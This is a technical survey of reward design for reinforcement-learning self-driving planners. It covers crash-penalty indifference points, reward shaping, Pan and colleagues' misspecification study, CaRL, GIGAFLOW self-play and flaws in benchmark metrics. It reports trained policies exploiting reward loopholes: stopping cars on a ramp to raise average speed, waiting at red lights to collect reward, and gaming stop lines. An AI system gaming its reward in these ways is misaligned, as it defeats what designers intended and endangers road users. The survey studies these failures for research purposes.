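Comparing drives can also reveal a fault in a reward term that looks harmless. Suppose the reward is proportional to the share of the route completed. A taxi that always stops halfway then gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the taxi that cancels, since being left halfway is often worse than staying at home.

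### The crash rate at which driving stops paying

A reward can have the right order and still tolerate far too many crashes. To measure this, suppose that the car arrives with probability *p* and otherwise crashes halfway. The indifference point is the value of *p* at which driving and staying parked have the same average return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrival}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

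A simple reward might give +1 per metre and −1,000 per crash. On a one-kilometre route, arriving earns 1,000, crashing halfway earns 500 − 1,000 = −500, and staying parked earns 0. The equation gives *p* = 1/3, or one arrival for every two crashes. Those three drives cover 1,000 + 500 + 500 = 2,000 metres and include two crashes, so the indifference point is one crash per kilometre. The route length makes no difference, because a crash always cancels the reward for 1,000 metres. A car that crashes every 1.1 kilometres would get a higher return by driving than by staying parked.

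The crowd-driving reward is the strictest that Knox and colleagues found. It deducts 0.1 for every tenth of a second, 0.1 for every step with acceleration, and 1,000 × (*v*² + 0.5) for a crash at *v* metres per second. The 40-metre route takes 29.6 seconds, an average of 1.35 metres per second, and a crash at that speed deducts about 2,330 points. The smaller deductions bring the total for a crash halfway along the route to −2,342. (Knox and colleagues print −515.71, apparently by mistake, since their final result fits −2,342.) A car that stays parked for the full two minutes loses 120 points. Driving and staying parked therefore score equally when the car's probability of arriving is *p* = 0.962, or about 25 arrivals per crash, compared with about 5 for the junction reward.

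For comparison, Knox and colleagues used police-reported crashes in the United States. They estimate that a car at the crowd reward's indifference point crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, and they put a drunk driver's risk at 37 times a sober one's. Multiplying out gives these approximate distances:

| Reward or driver | Distance per crash |
|---|---|
| Junction reward, at indifference | 0.11 km |
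| +1 per metre, −1,000 per crash, at indifference | 1 km |
| Crowd reward, at indifference | 1.02 km |
| Drunk driver aged 16 or 17 | about 2,000 km |
| Sober driver aged 16 or 17 | about 75,000 km |

The comparison makes the rewards look somewhat worse than they are, because police reports miss many minor bumps and the car in the crowd moves at walking pace. But these differences probably don't account for a factor of 2,000. Even the last row is a low standard, since 16- and 17-year-olds crash more per kilometre than any other age group in the data.

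The indifference point also matters once the car is on the road. Under the simple reward, in a drive of fixed duration, pulling out five seconds sooner at 10 metres a second earns 50 extra points, which outweighs a crash risk of up to 5%, or somewhat less if a crash also ends the drive. With the crash penalty of 75 million points needed to match the sober teenager, the same five seconds would justify a risk of only one in 1.5 million.

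A penalty that large brings back the noise in the return that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues described in 2016. It can also teach a planner early in training not to move, as happened to Zhang and colleagues' planner when its reward contained only the safety term. Researchers who chose small penalties had practical reasons.

Knox and colleagues propose starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. Either should get the car moving, but the noise from rare crashes remains, so a reward that passes this check may still be unusable for training.

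### Extra reward for intermediate behaviour

Arrivals and crashes are rare, so a reward based only on them gives an untrained policy little to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for behaviour that usually goes with good driving. The first check concerns this practice, called reward shaping. Designers in the audited papers penalized leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes, turning the wheel and, in one case, having the turn signal on. Others rewarded overtaking. Each of these can discourage good driving in some situations. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes reduces the reward for moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

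Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if it adds the same total to every drive from a given starting point. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to guarantee this. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and pays out the change in potential at each step:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over a drive of *T* steps, the discounted sum of these payments loses all its middle terms:

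$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. The policy does not affect the starting state, so this term shifts every policy's return from that state by the same amount and does not change which policy is best.

Suppose the true reward is 1,000 points for arriving, and the designer wants to add a point for every metre of progress, without discounting. The potential is the car's progress in metres. A car that crashes after 500 metres has collected 500 progress points, but it loses them all because the potential drops to zero when the drive ends. A car that arrives also loses its progress points but keeps the 1,000 for arriving. Driving in a circle back to the same spot gains nothing. The progress points still help training because the car receives them immediately for each step towards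 the destination.

Without the deduction at the end, the crashed car scores 500 points more than a parked one. If the reward counts metres driven instead of progress, a car can also circle forever and keep collecting reward.

A penalty for leaving the lane centre also takes points from a car for every moment it is off-centre while steering around an obstacle, and the car never recovers them. This loss may be too small to matter next to the penalty for a crash, but designers can judge that only if they state what they want separately from what they added to speed up learning. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping and none made that separation. Faster learning can hide the damage, because the policy improves sooner even though the best result it can reach is now worse. CaRL later reported that shaped rewards also hold back training at large scale.

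### Loopholes, gaps and tuning

In the racing game, the trained cars stayed in the middle of the track instead of taking the fastest line, because the reward deducted points for distance from the middle. Knox and colleagues count this as a loophole, meaning bad behaviour that increases the return. To confirm a suspected loophole, they suggest estimating the return of a drive with the odd behaviour and of the same drive with only that behaviour removed. If the return is lower without the behaviour, the reward encourages it. They found no car that circled endlessly for points, perhaps because designers had noticed such failures and changed the reward before publishing.

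Outcomes missing from a reward are easier to find with a list of what it should cover. The audit's list has eight entries: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside. A reward that counts progress but ignores passengers gives the planner no reason to avoid hard acceleration and jerky steering. A reward can also count the same outcome twice. If one term penalizes collisions and another penalizes repair costs, a dented bumper is penalized under both. The designer has to separate the two terms rather than delete one, because the collision term also covers injuries and the repair term also covers ordinary wear.

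All eight research groups that described how they designed their reward had trained a policy, watched it drive, changed the reward and tried again. A reward tuned this way may work only with the algorithm and the simulated roads used for tuning. The tuning also gives that algorithm an unfair advantage in comparisons with others.

The check for incomplete descriptions found some basic gaps. The lead researcher of one highway-driving paper did not know how many simulated seconds a time step lasted. The paper's reward function rewarded speed at every step and deducted 10 for a collision, so without the length of a step, nobody can calculate how many seconds of fast driving would offset the penalty for a collision.

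Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money instead of tuning the reward. Governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. Pricing the other outcomes would be harder, especially legal violations and passenger comfort, but the crash penalty would at least be based on something other than what made training work.

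### Stopping on the ramp to raise the average speed

Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the trial versions they used to tune the reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, showed why a reward that looked fine in short trials may fail when training runs longer. They trained policies on deliberately flawed rewards and scored them with the intended rewards. In one test, a policy trained with PPO controlled the acceleration of simulated cars joining a highway from a ramp, while the cars already on the highway drove like humans. The intended reward favoured short average commutes and gentle acceleration. The flawed reward replaced commute time with the average speed of all cars.

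A stationary car affects average speed and average trip time very differently, though the two measures sound equivalent. Suppose, for illustration, that 19 cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, everyone slows to 25 metres a second and each trip takes 40 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other 19 drive at 30 metres a second, and the average speed rises to 28.5 even though one car is at zero. But if the waiting car's trip takes five minutes, the average trip lengthens to about 47 seconds. However long the car waits, it lowers the average speed by only one car's share, while its trip time keeps growing.

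Pan and colleagues varied the size of the policy's neural network. Policies with small networks merged the cars onto the highway, which slowed traffic there slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed but made the average commute significantly longer. The behavior changed abruptly at a certain network size, so the change was hard to predict from results with small networks.

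The intended reward fell under three of the four flawed traffic rewards. One of the three gave too little weight to lane changes, one measured speed only near the merge, and one used average speed in place of commute time. The intended reward did not fall under the fourth, which gave too little weight to acceleration. When Pan and colleagues let a policy choose acceleration in finer steps, the intended reward fell while the flawed one stayed roughly the same.

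They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small network they trusted, but none of the three detectors would be dependable. With the average-speed reward, two detectors based on the average difference in actions scored 53% and 55%, where guessing scores 50%. The third, based on how widely the difference varied, scored 71%.

The policy in this experiment managed traffic for everyone, whereas a normal planner drives one car and isn't rewarded for the speed of other cars, so parking on the ramp would be an odd result for it. But with a normal planner too, a stronger policy can turn a harmless-looking substitution in the reward into bad behaviour. Someone could have found this flaw before any training by comparing two complete runs by hand, one with the merge and one without, but only if they had thought of a car that never merges.

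### Repairing the reward from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, aim to replace manual tuning with a procedure that learns from comparisons. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the designer's reward and learns a correction *g* to add to it:

$$r_{\text{repaired}}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{designer}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

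Here *s*′ is the state that the action leads to. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record runs from this policy and from a reference policy, which can be a rough imitation of human driving.
3. Ask which run is better in each pair.
4. Fit a neural network for *g* to all the answers so far, then start again.

Many corrections could fit the same answers, so the training objective narrows the choice. It keeps *g* close to zero for pairs that the designer's reward already ranked correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, it favours lowering the worse run's return over raising the better one's, on the assumption that most flawed reward functions give too much reward for some behaviour. In the merge, that means lowering only the reward for waiting on the ramp. The preference for small corrections weakens as more data comes in, so the method can still correct a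 reward that is too low.

The only driving task that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried was the same highway merge with the same average-speed reward. The repaired reward produced better traffic flow than the reference policy, and new policies trained on it from scratch came close to the best achievable result. But repairing the reward worked about as well as learning a new one entirely from comparisons. With nine repetitions of each method, the repair never had a statistically significant lead over all the alternatives at the same stage, whereas it did at some stage in the three other tasks, which involved pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and a small grid world. The driving results therefore suggest that repair can work, but they don't show that it needs fewer comparisons than learning a new reward.

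In a second test on the merge, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues introduced a different fault by removing the vehicle speed term from the correct reward, which then undervalued flowing traffic. One round of comparisons was enough to repair the reward.

The researchers generated the answers from the correct reward, with some random errors, instead of collecting them from people. Each round on the merge used 361 answers, so human judges would have to watch hundreds of complete traffic runs and notice that a few cars never left the ramp. A repaired reward can also have its own faults, as rewards built from human ratings do. Training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse in the insulin task, but not in the merge.

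The correct reward in the merge measured traffic flow, so the experiment does not test whether comparisons can repair a crash penalty. Rare crashes would be difficult to correct this way because judges can't mark down a crash they don't see. The 361 comparisons came from pairing 19 runs of the trained policy with 19 of the reference policy. If the trained policy crashes once in 10,000 runs, the chance that its 19 runs include a crash is about 0.2%.

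## CaRL and GIGAFLOW: simple rewards at every time step

Most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues audited summed several terms for how a car should drive. In 2025, researchers at the University of Tübingen and at Apple published two planners trained with simpler rewards and on far more simulated driving. Tübingen's CaRL earns reward almost entirely for progress along its route. Apple's GIGAFLOW learns by driving among copies of itself. Both planners issue a control command at each time step and receive a reward for it.

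### Progress, scaled down by infractions

CaRL is a small network with 2 million weights. Its input is a picture of the scene from above, drawn from the simulator's exact data, and its outputs are steering and either throttle or braking. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, train it with PPO on this reward:

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod_i p_{i,t} \; - \; T$$

*RC* is the percentage of the route that the car completes during the step, so a whole route yields at most 100 points. Each factor *p* stands for one minor infraction. It equals 1 unless the car commits that infraction, which lowers it towards 0. Serious infractions end the episode and so cut off all further reward. *T* is a small extra deduction for the worst of them.

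| Infraction in CARLA | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in oncoming lanes | No reward for progress |
| Leaving the lane centre, outside junctions | Factor falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | Factor falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h over it |
| Being on course to collide within a second | Progress counts half for the next 500 steps |
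| Harsh acceleration, jerk or turning | Progress counts as little as half for the next 500 steps |
| Colliding or running a red light | Episode ends, minus 1 point |
| Leaving the road, running a stop sign, straying 30 metres from the route or standing still for 90 seconds | Episode ends |

The training routes are one kilometre long and the simulator takes ten steps a second, so a car driving at 10 metres a second earns 0.1 points per step. If the car is halfway between the lane centre and the marking, the reward halves to 0.05. If it is also 4 km/h over the limit, the reward halves again to 0.025. A stationary car earns nothing.

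This reward still fails one of Knox and colleagues' checks, because crashing can score higher than staying parked. Without discounting, a car that arrives gets 100 points, a car that crashes halfway gets 49 and a parked car gets 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep the deduction *T* small because an untrained planner would learn not to set off if it were large.

With a discount factor of 0.99, future progress at 10 metres a second is worth about 10 points at any moment well before the destination. A crash forfeits those points and deducts one more, for a total loss of 11. Waiting a second for a gap only postpones them, which lowers the return by about 1. Going immediately therefore has the higher return as long as the risk of a crash is below about 9%.

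The penalty for being on course to collide makes the car drive more carefully. It halves the reward for 50 seconds, which takes away about 5 points, much more than the car loses by waiting a second. But the penalty depends on a forecast that covers only one second and assumes that everyone keeps their present speed, so it doesn't change when a child might run out from behind a parked van.

### Why the older reward failed with larger mini-batches

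Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with that of Roach, a popular CARLA planner from 2021. Roach's reward adds up terms for how close the car's speed, position and heading are to desired values calculated by hand-written rules. The planner gets detailed guidance at every step, but it also learns any mistakes in the rules.

One such mistake involved traffic lights. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward at every step. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and early in training some planners learned to wait through the green light for the next red. Many later stopped doing this, but one fully trained planner still slowed from 4 to 3 metres a second as it approached a green light and sped up again after passing it. CaRL's reward avoids this problem because it gives nothing for waiting.

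The main experiment varied the mini-batch, the number of recorded steps that PPO averages to calculate one change to the weights. These are driving scores out of 100, averaged over five training runs:

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 steps | Mini-batch of 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's sum of speed, position and heading terms | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL's progress reward | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, the planner trained on Roach's reward got stuck standing still on many routes, which gives good position and heading rewards but a poor speed reward. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps removes noise that would otherwise push the planner out of this behavior. The planner may also have needed more updates, since by the end of training it had begun to accelerate but could not yet steer. If both runs used the same total number of steps, as the settings suggest, the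 larger mini-batch allowed only a quarter as many updates. CaRL's reward improved the score under the same restriction, though, so the two rewards do behave differently.

At their best settings in this experiment, the two rewards led to scores of 38 and 34, a difference within the variation between training runs. Large mini-batches let many simulators run in parallel, so Jaeger and colleagues could then increase training from 10 million steps to 300 million, about 350 days of driving, and the driving score rose from 31 to 64. The longer training took a week on one server with eight A100 graphics processors and 108 processor cores.

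### CaRL's scores in CARLA and nuPlan

The CARLA test, longest6 v2, has 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with 5 to 21 dangerous situations. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions.

| Planner | Method | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% |
| PlanT | imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
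| Roach | reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% |

CaRL hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach did. PDM-Lite did even better, but it is given advance information about which kind of dangerous situation is coming and has special rules for some kinds. Jaeger and colleagues had to reconstruct Think2Drive to get its result, because its developers had not released their code.

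CaRL's low route completion comes mostly from wrong turns, especially missed motorway exits, and the reward is not the main cause. When the input image showed the full route, the planner followed it closely and changed lanes at the marked places even when another car was there, although the reward let it choose its own lane. Jaeger and colleagues then drew the route only inside junctions. At 10 million training steps, this change had reduced vehicle collisions by about a third, but the planner took more wrong turns and its driving score dropped from 41 to 31. More training recovered much of the loss.

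Scenes in nuPlan last 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner, and after finishing, the car has no progress reward left to lose by crashing. PPO planners trained this way drove aggressively and did less to avoid collisions. Jaeger and colleagues therefore added a survival bonus of 0.4 points per step, up to 60 points per scene, and scaled the progress reward down to 40 points.

The bonus also puts drives in the order most people would choose. A car that arrives gets 100 points, one that stays parked without incident gets 60, and one that crashes halfway through both the route and the scene gets just under 50. But driving has a higher average return than parking even if the car arrives on only a quarter of its trips and crashes halfway on the rest.

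After 500 million steps, CaRL's nuPlan scores were these:

| Planner | Other traffic follows the recording | Other vehicles react |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| CaRL with a reward matched to nuPlan's score | 93.9 | 93.1 |
| Replay of the human drive | 93.5 | 80.3 |

The planner in the fourth row was trained for a billion steps with a reward that adds up progress, time to collision, speed and comfort in the same proportions as nuPlan's score. In early trials in CARLA, a summed reward like this performed worse because the planner could get stuck standing still. That cannot happen in nuPlan, because the car starts each scene at the human driver's speed and recorded traffic may hit it if it stops. Canevaro and colleagues probably used this version of CaRL in their tests with jolts, since theirs scored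 94 when undisturbed.

A difference of a point or two means little, as the human driver's scores in the last row show. The human driver scores 13 points lower when other vehicles react, because the replayed car cannot respond to traffic that now moves differently. Even in recorded traffic, the human score loses 2.7 points because nuPlan's standard controller follows the human path imprecisely. CaRL avoids that loss by issuing its own commands.

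### CarPlanner: a human drive as the target

CarPlanner also rewards every step, but its steps are successive positions within one plan, and its reward includes the penalty for distance from the human drive. CaRL's reward has no such human reference. Jaeger and colleagues count CarPlanner among the planners with a "desired state" in the reward and object that such rewards treat the reference as if it were optimal. Under such a reward, a planner is penalized for taking a better path than the human driver's.

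The objection is weaker for CarPlanner than for Roach, since a human driver is a better reference than a few hand-written rules. Following a human driver also teaches habits that nobody has to specify. Without the lane-centre factor, CaRL learned to ignore lanes and use any drivable surface, so Jaeger and colleagues had to write lane-keeping into the reward.

Zhang and colleagues describe CarPlanner as the first planner trained by reinforcement learning to beat the best imitation-trained and rule-based planners on nuPlan. This is true only in recorded traffic. When the other vehicles reacted to the planner's car, PDM-Closed scored slightly higher. CarPlanner's score of 91.1 in reactive traffic is not directly comparable with CaRL's 90.6. The two papers report different scores for PDM-Closed, so they apparently tested on different scenes.

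### GIGAFLOW: traffic made of copies

CaRL's training traffic follows rules or recordings. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple instead use self-play, in which every road user learns at the same time. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, runs 38,400 small worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each. A single network with 6 million weights controls all of them, including lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. Each road user starts at a random place on one of eight maps and has to reach a series of random destinations. Merges, jams and crowded roundabouts arise unscripted because many road users are trying to reach their destinations at once.

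The reward encourages reaching the destinations, avoiding collisions and staying aligned in the lane, and penalises running red lights or stop signs and making harsh movements. Each road user has its own randomly chosen weights for these terms and receives them as part of its input. Some therefore drive cautiously, others run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. Each must learn to cope with the others without seeing their weights.

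After training, a developer can make the same network drive more or less cautiously by changing the reward weights in its input. The developer can therefore wait until after training to choose the trade-off between safety and speed, but still has to choose it before the car drives.

GIGAFLOW's reward is a weighted sum of many terms, and it was trained with batches of 256,000 steps, so such sums can work at a very large scale. This suggests that Roach's difficulty came more from its rule-based targets for speed and position, which a stationary car can partly satisfy, than from adding terms together. Varying the weights may also have helped GIGAFLOW, because a policy that stops improving under one set of weights may still improve under another.

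The planner learns little from most moments of driving. On an empty straight road, the value network predicts the return accurately, so the advantage is close to zero. GIGAFLOW therefore drops up to 80% of the recorded steps, the ones with advantages closest to zero, and trains on the rest, where a command turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days on a single machine. It costs under $8,000 at the cloud prices Cusumano-Towner and colleagues quote. They also tested how the planner improved with training, using a motorway where an accident blocks all lanes but one. After about 3 million kilometres, cars in the farthest lane sometimes managed to merge, but not reliably. After about 90 million, all of them did. A planner with a hundredth of the final training would have looked competent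 in ordinary traffic but failed in some harder situations.

### Results on roads it had not seen

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the network, without further training, in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator that uses Waymo's recordings. It scored higher than the best earlier planner in all three, including 93.8 against 92.1 in nuPlan's reactive traffic. The road layouts in nuPlan and Waymax were new to it, but CARLA's were partly familiar because the training maps were altered versions of them. Jaeger and colleagues add that the route information in Waymax reveals which lane the human driver used, which can give the planner the answer.

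The network collided in 15 of the 1,118 nuPlan scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and blamed nine on faulty starting positions or sensor noise in the recordings, four on recorded pedestrians who walked into the car, and two on other vehicles that ignored traffic lights. They attributed five of the 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes to avoidable errors by the network. The developers made these judgments themselves, but they released videos of the cases so others can check.

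Jaeger and colleagues point out that CaRL nearly matches GIGAFLOW in nuPlan, scoring 93.1 against 93.8, after a billion training steps instead of a trillion. The total computation is similar, because GIGAFLOW simulates each step much faster. CaRL also had the advantage of training on nuPlan scenes with a reward matched to nuPlan's score, while GIGAFLOW used no nuPlan data.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

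In GIGAFLOW's best-known result, its cars travelled more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with an average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for human drivers in the United States, and with a stricter count in San Francisco of one crash per 24,800 kilometres.

The comparison is weak evidence of safety on real roads. For this test, the researchers reduced random disturbances to the cars' motion, let the planner issue commands more often and gave every road user reward weights that put safety first, so all the other drivers were careful copies of the same network. The cars also received their neighbours' positions and speeds directly instead of detecting them. The figure shows that the network can drive among drivers like itself for a very long time without making a mistake, which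 earlier simulated traffic had not achieved.

At such low crash rates, errors in the simulator matter as much as errors in driving. Some of the maps had gaps in the road surface less than a millimetre wide, and the simulator counted cars that touched one as having left the road. The team watched videos of incidents, fixed the bugs they found, retrained the planner, then repeated the process. They report that this improved training as well as test scores, since a penalty caused by a bug also changes the planner's weights. A simulator can also fail to register a collision, and watching incident videos would not reveal that bug because no incident is recorded.

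### Drivers who don't know the copies' habits

Copies of one network can settle on habits that work only among themselves. Suppose that, at a narrow gap, they all learn to let the faster car go first. They never collide, so the reward never falls, and nothing in training distinguishes this habit from the right of way that people follow. On the road, a car driven by this network may crash into a slower human driver who expects to go first because the law says so.

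GIGAFLOW's varied reward weights make such private habits less likely, and its driving resembles human driving to some extent. It scored 0.62 in a Waymo test of realistic behaviour in simulated road users, beating several models trained on human data. But *SPACeR* (2025) still describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play in real cars. It therefore adds a reward for actions that are likely under a model of human driving.

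A later attempt to reproduce the approach ran into this problem. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes planners trained by self-play on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where the researchers hope to use them on real roads. In specially built tests, the planners usually turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions without collisions. In CARLA and Waymax they did worse than GIGAFLOW, partly because they relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. They also ignored stop signs and learned to gain reward improperly at traffic-light stop lines. The reward was meant to cover both signs and lights, so including a term for a rule does not ensure that the planner learns to follow it.

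A little human data can help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), recorded driving keeps the self-play planner close to human behaviour. The table shows the share of test scenes with a collision that was the planner's fault, when a standard rule-based model controlled the other vehicles:

| Maps used in self-play | No human data | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
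|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 33.1% | 37.3% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 16.8% | 21.8% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | | |

Half an hour of human driving data prevented roughly a quarter to two fifths of these collisions. Three hours helped less, which is hard to explain if the benefit comes simply from seeing more human driving. More varied roads helped far more. With 10,000 maps and no human data, at-fault collisions fell to 3.2%. The other vehicles in the test followed rules, so even this result doesn't show how well the planner would interact with people.

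### From exact scenes to camera images

Neither CaRL nor GIGAFLOW has to detect pedestrians in images. GIGAFLOW adds some noise to its inputs and hides some road users, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that a working car would need much more accurate modelling of perception. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) moves towards this with a three-stage method.

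1. A small teacher network learns by self-play from exact scene data, with PPO and randomly weighted rewards as in GIGAFLOW.
2. A larger student network learns from simple rendered images, in which vehicles and people are boxes and traffic lights are small spheres. The student controls every car. At the states it reaches, the researchers start a copy of the simulation, let the teacher drive on from there and train the student to plan the path that the teacher took.
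3. The researchers adjust only the student's perception layers, using matched pairs of simulated and real images, so that real images produce the same internal signals as the boxes did.

Training the student directly by reinforcement learning would have taken too much computation, because every one of the billions of steps requires a pass through a large network. Imitating the teacher takes less computation and doesn't use human driving as a target. Because the student does the driving during training, it also learns to recover from its own mistakes.

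Rowe and colleagues tested the result in HUGSIM, a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes from camera data. They compared it with the same network design trained on human drives:

| Difficulty of the HUGSIM scenes | Trained on human drives | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.3 | 67.4 |
| Medium | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| Hard | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| Extreme | 32.5 | 21.6 |
| Average | 35.7 | 38.5 |

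Self-play matched human demonstrations without using any, which is a considerable achievement. But its higher average depends almost entirely on the medium scenes, and it did clearly worse in the extreme ones, where experience of rare situations should have helped most. It completed only about half of its route on average, as did the other version. The score also has the weakness that HUGSIM rates the path that a model plans, not the path that the car then drives, as Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) note in *Comfortably Stuck*.

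The reward still does not cover perception in this method. It trains only the teacher, which always receives everyone's position, and reinforcement learning ends two stages before the perception layers receive a real image.

### Outcomes without a penalty

The rewards would omit some things even with perfect perception. CaRL's reward deducts one point whether the car hits a pedestrian, brushes a parked car at walking pace or runs a red light. If a collision is unavoidable, the reward therefore doesn't favor the less harmful one, or braking to soften it. GIGAFLOW detects collisions but does not simulate what happens in them, so it has no measure of injury or damage for setting a finer penalty.

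In nuPlan, CaRL receives no penalty for running red lights or stop signs. Jaeger and colleagues left these penalties out because nuPlan's score ignores such violations and because the recordings show human drivers crossing the marked areas on red, partly due to labelling errors. The planner can still learn to stop at a red light if crossing traffic would hit it, but at an empty junction the reward favours driving on. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that running a red light can also improve the nuPlan score by avoiding hard braking and gaining distance. In CARLA, the penalty for running a red light is nearly as large as the one for hitting another vehicle.

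CaRL also cannot use turn signals, since it controls only steering, throttle and brakes. Even if it could, signalling would earn nothing unless the simulated drivers responded to it. Many human driving conventions help because other people understand them, so a simulator whose drivers do not understand them gives the planner no reason to learn them.

### A benchmark that rated stuck cars as comfortable

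CaRL's progress reward gives nothing to a car that stands still, whereas the comfort score in Bench2Drive gave such a car credit. Bench2Drive is a CARLA-based benchmark widely used to test camera-based driving models. It has 220 routes, each with one difficult situation. The comfort score divides a drive into one-second segments and measures the share in which acceleration, jerk and turning stay within limits derived from human driving.

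A stationary car meets every comfort limit, so time spent stuck counts as comfortable. If a car drives for 20 seconds, comfortably for half of them, and then gets stuck for three minutes, it has 190 comfortable seconds out of 200 and scores 95%. A car that drives for all 200 seconds, comfortably for 140 of them, scores 70%.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, mostly at BMW or the Technical University of Munich, found this pattern in eight driving models. The correlation between a model's comfort score and the time it spent standing still was 0.97, so the score mostly measured standing still. Programming errors made the score less reliable. For example, the benchmark assumed ten measurements a second when CARLA supplied twenty, which doubled the calculated jerk and failed cars that were driving acceptably.

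Fixing the errors would not have been enough, because any score that counts seconds rewards standing still. The researchers instead scored comfort per metre driven, and the correlation fell to 0.06. The apparent conflict between driving well and driving comfortably also disappeared when they compared models at the same speed. Roach's speed reward had the same flaw as the original comfort score, since it rewarded the car for every second at a red light. CaRL also includes comfort, but only as a factor that multiplies progress.

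Bench2Drive's main driving score had a different problem, which was that the benchmark's controller did not always follow the path a model planned. The controller was meant to turn that path into steering, but in certain conditions it ignored the path and steered towards the next point on the route. In some scenarios this happened in more than half of all frames. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched this behaviour off on a ten-route subset, the well-known model UniAD fell from 53.4 to 19.8 and no longer completed any route successfully. Another model, VAD, stayed at about 52.

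The benchmark also placed the route points roughly ten times farther ahead than in the models' training data. Correcting this as well raised UniAD's score to 26.1 and VAD's to 59.3. The test used only ten routes, but the fall in UniAD's score is too large to be due to chance alone. The researchers also ran a car that used no camera input, drove at a constant 5 metres a second and steered towards the route points. It scored 48.6 under the original rules, within five points of both models' scores.

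CaRL and GIGAFLOW were not among the models tested, and their CARLA scores come from other benchmarks. Bench2Drive's faults matter more for the camera-based planners that come after them, because a developer who used the benchmark to choose between two rewards could pick the one whose planner got stuck more often or left more of the steering to the controller.

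## RAD: separate credit for steering and for speed

A car that runs into the vehicle in front has usually braked too late, and its steering may have been faultless. CaRL and GIGAFLOW apply one reward to the whole command, so the crash penalty discourages the steering as well as the lack of braking. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner that chooses steering and speed separately, and it applies each kind of penalty to only one of the two choices. The researchers work at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and at Horizon Robotics, a Chinese maker of driving chips and software. Their planner also uses camera images, which CaRL and GIGAFLOW never receive.

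### Street scenes rebuilt from recordings

The images come from 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a recorded scene from a very large number of small, soft-edged blobs. Each blob has a position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. To make an image, software projects the blobs onto the view of a virtual camera and blends them. To fit the blobs to the scene, it compares these images with real photographs taken from the same spots and adjusts the blobs until the images match. The virtual camera can then move to places where the recording car never was, so a planner can take its own course through the street.

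Gao and colleagues picked 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision from 2,000 hours of human driving, and rebuilt each one as a separate scene. They trained in 3,968 of these scenes and kept 337 for testing. The other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner's car does.

The rebuilt street is most accurate near the recorded path, because the cameras photographed it from there. Gao and colleagues acknowledge faults in views the recording did not cover, in low light, and in pedestrians, whose bodies change shape as they walk. They end a run after any collision or large departure from the human driver's path, because the images after that point are usually too noisy to learn from.

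### Two choices for each half second

RAD's action is the distance the car will cover in the next half second, forwards and sideways. There are 61 forward options, from 0 to 15 metres in steps of 25 centimetres, and 61 sideways options, from 75 centimetres left to 75 centimetres right in steps of 2.5 centimetres. The network gives each option a probability, then draws one forward option and one sideways option.

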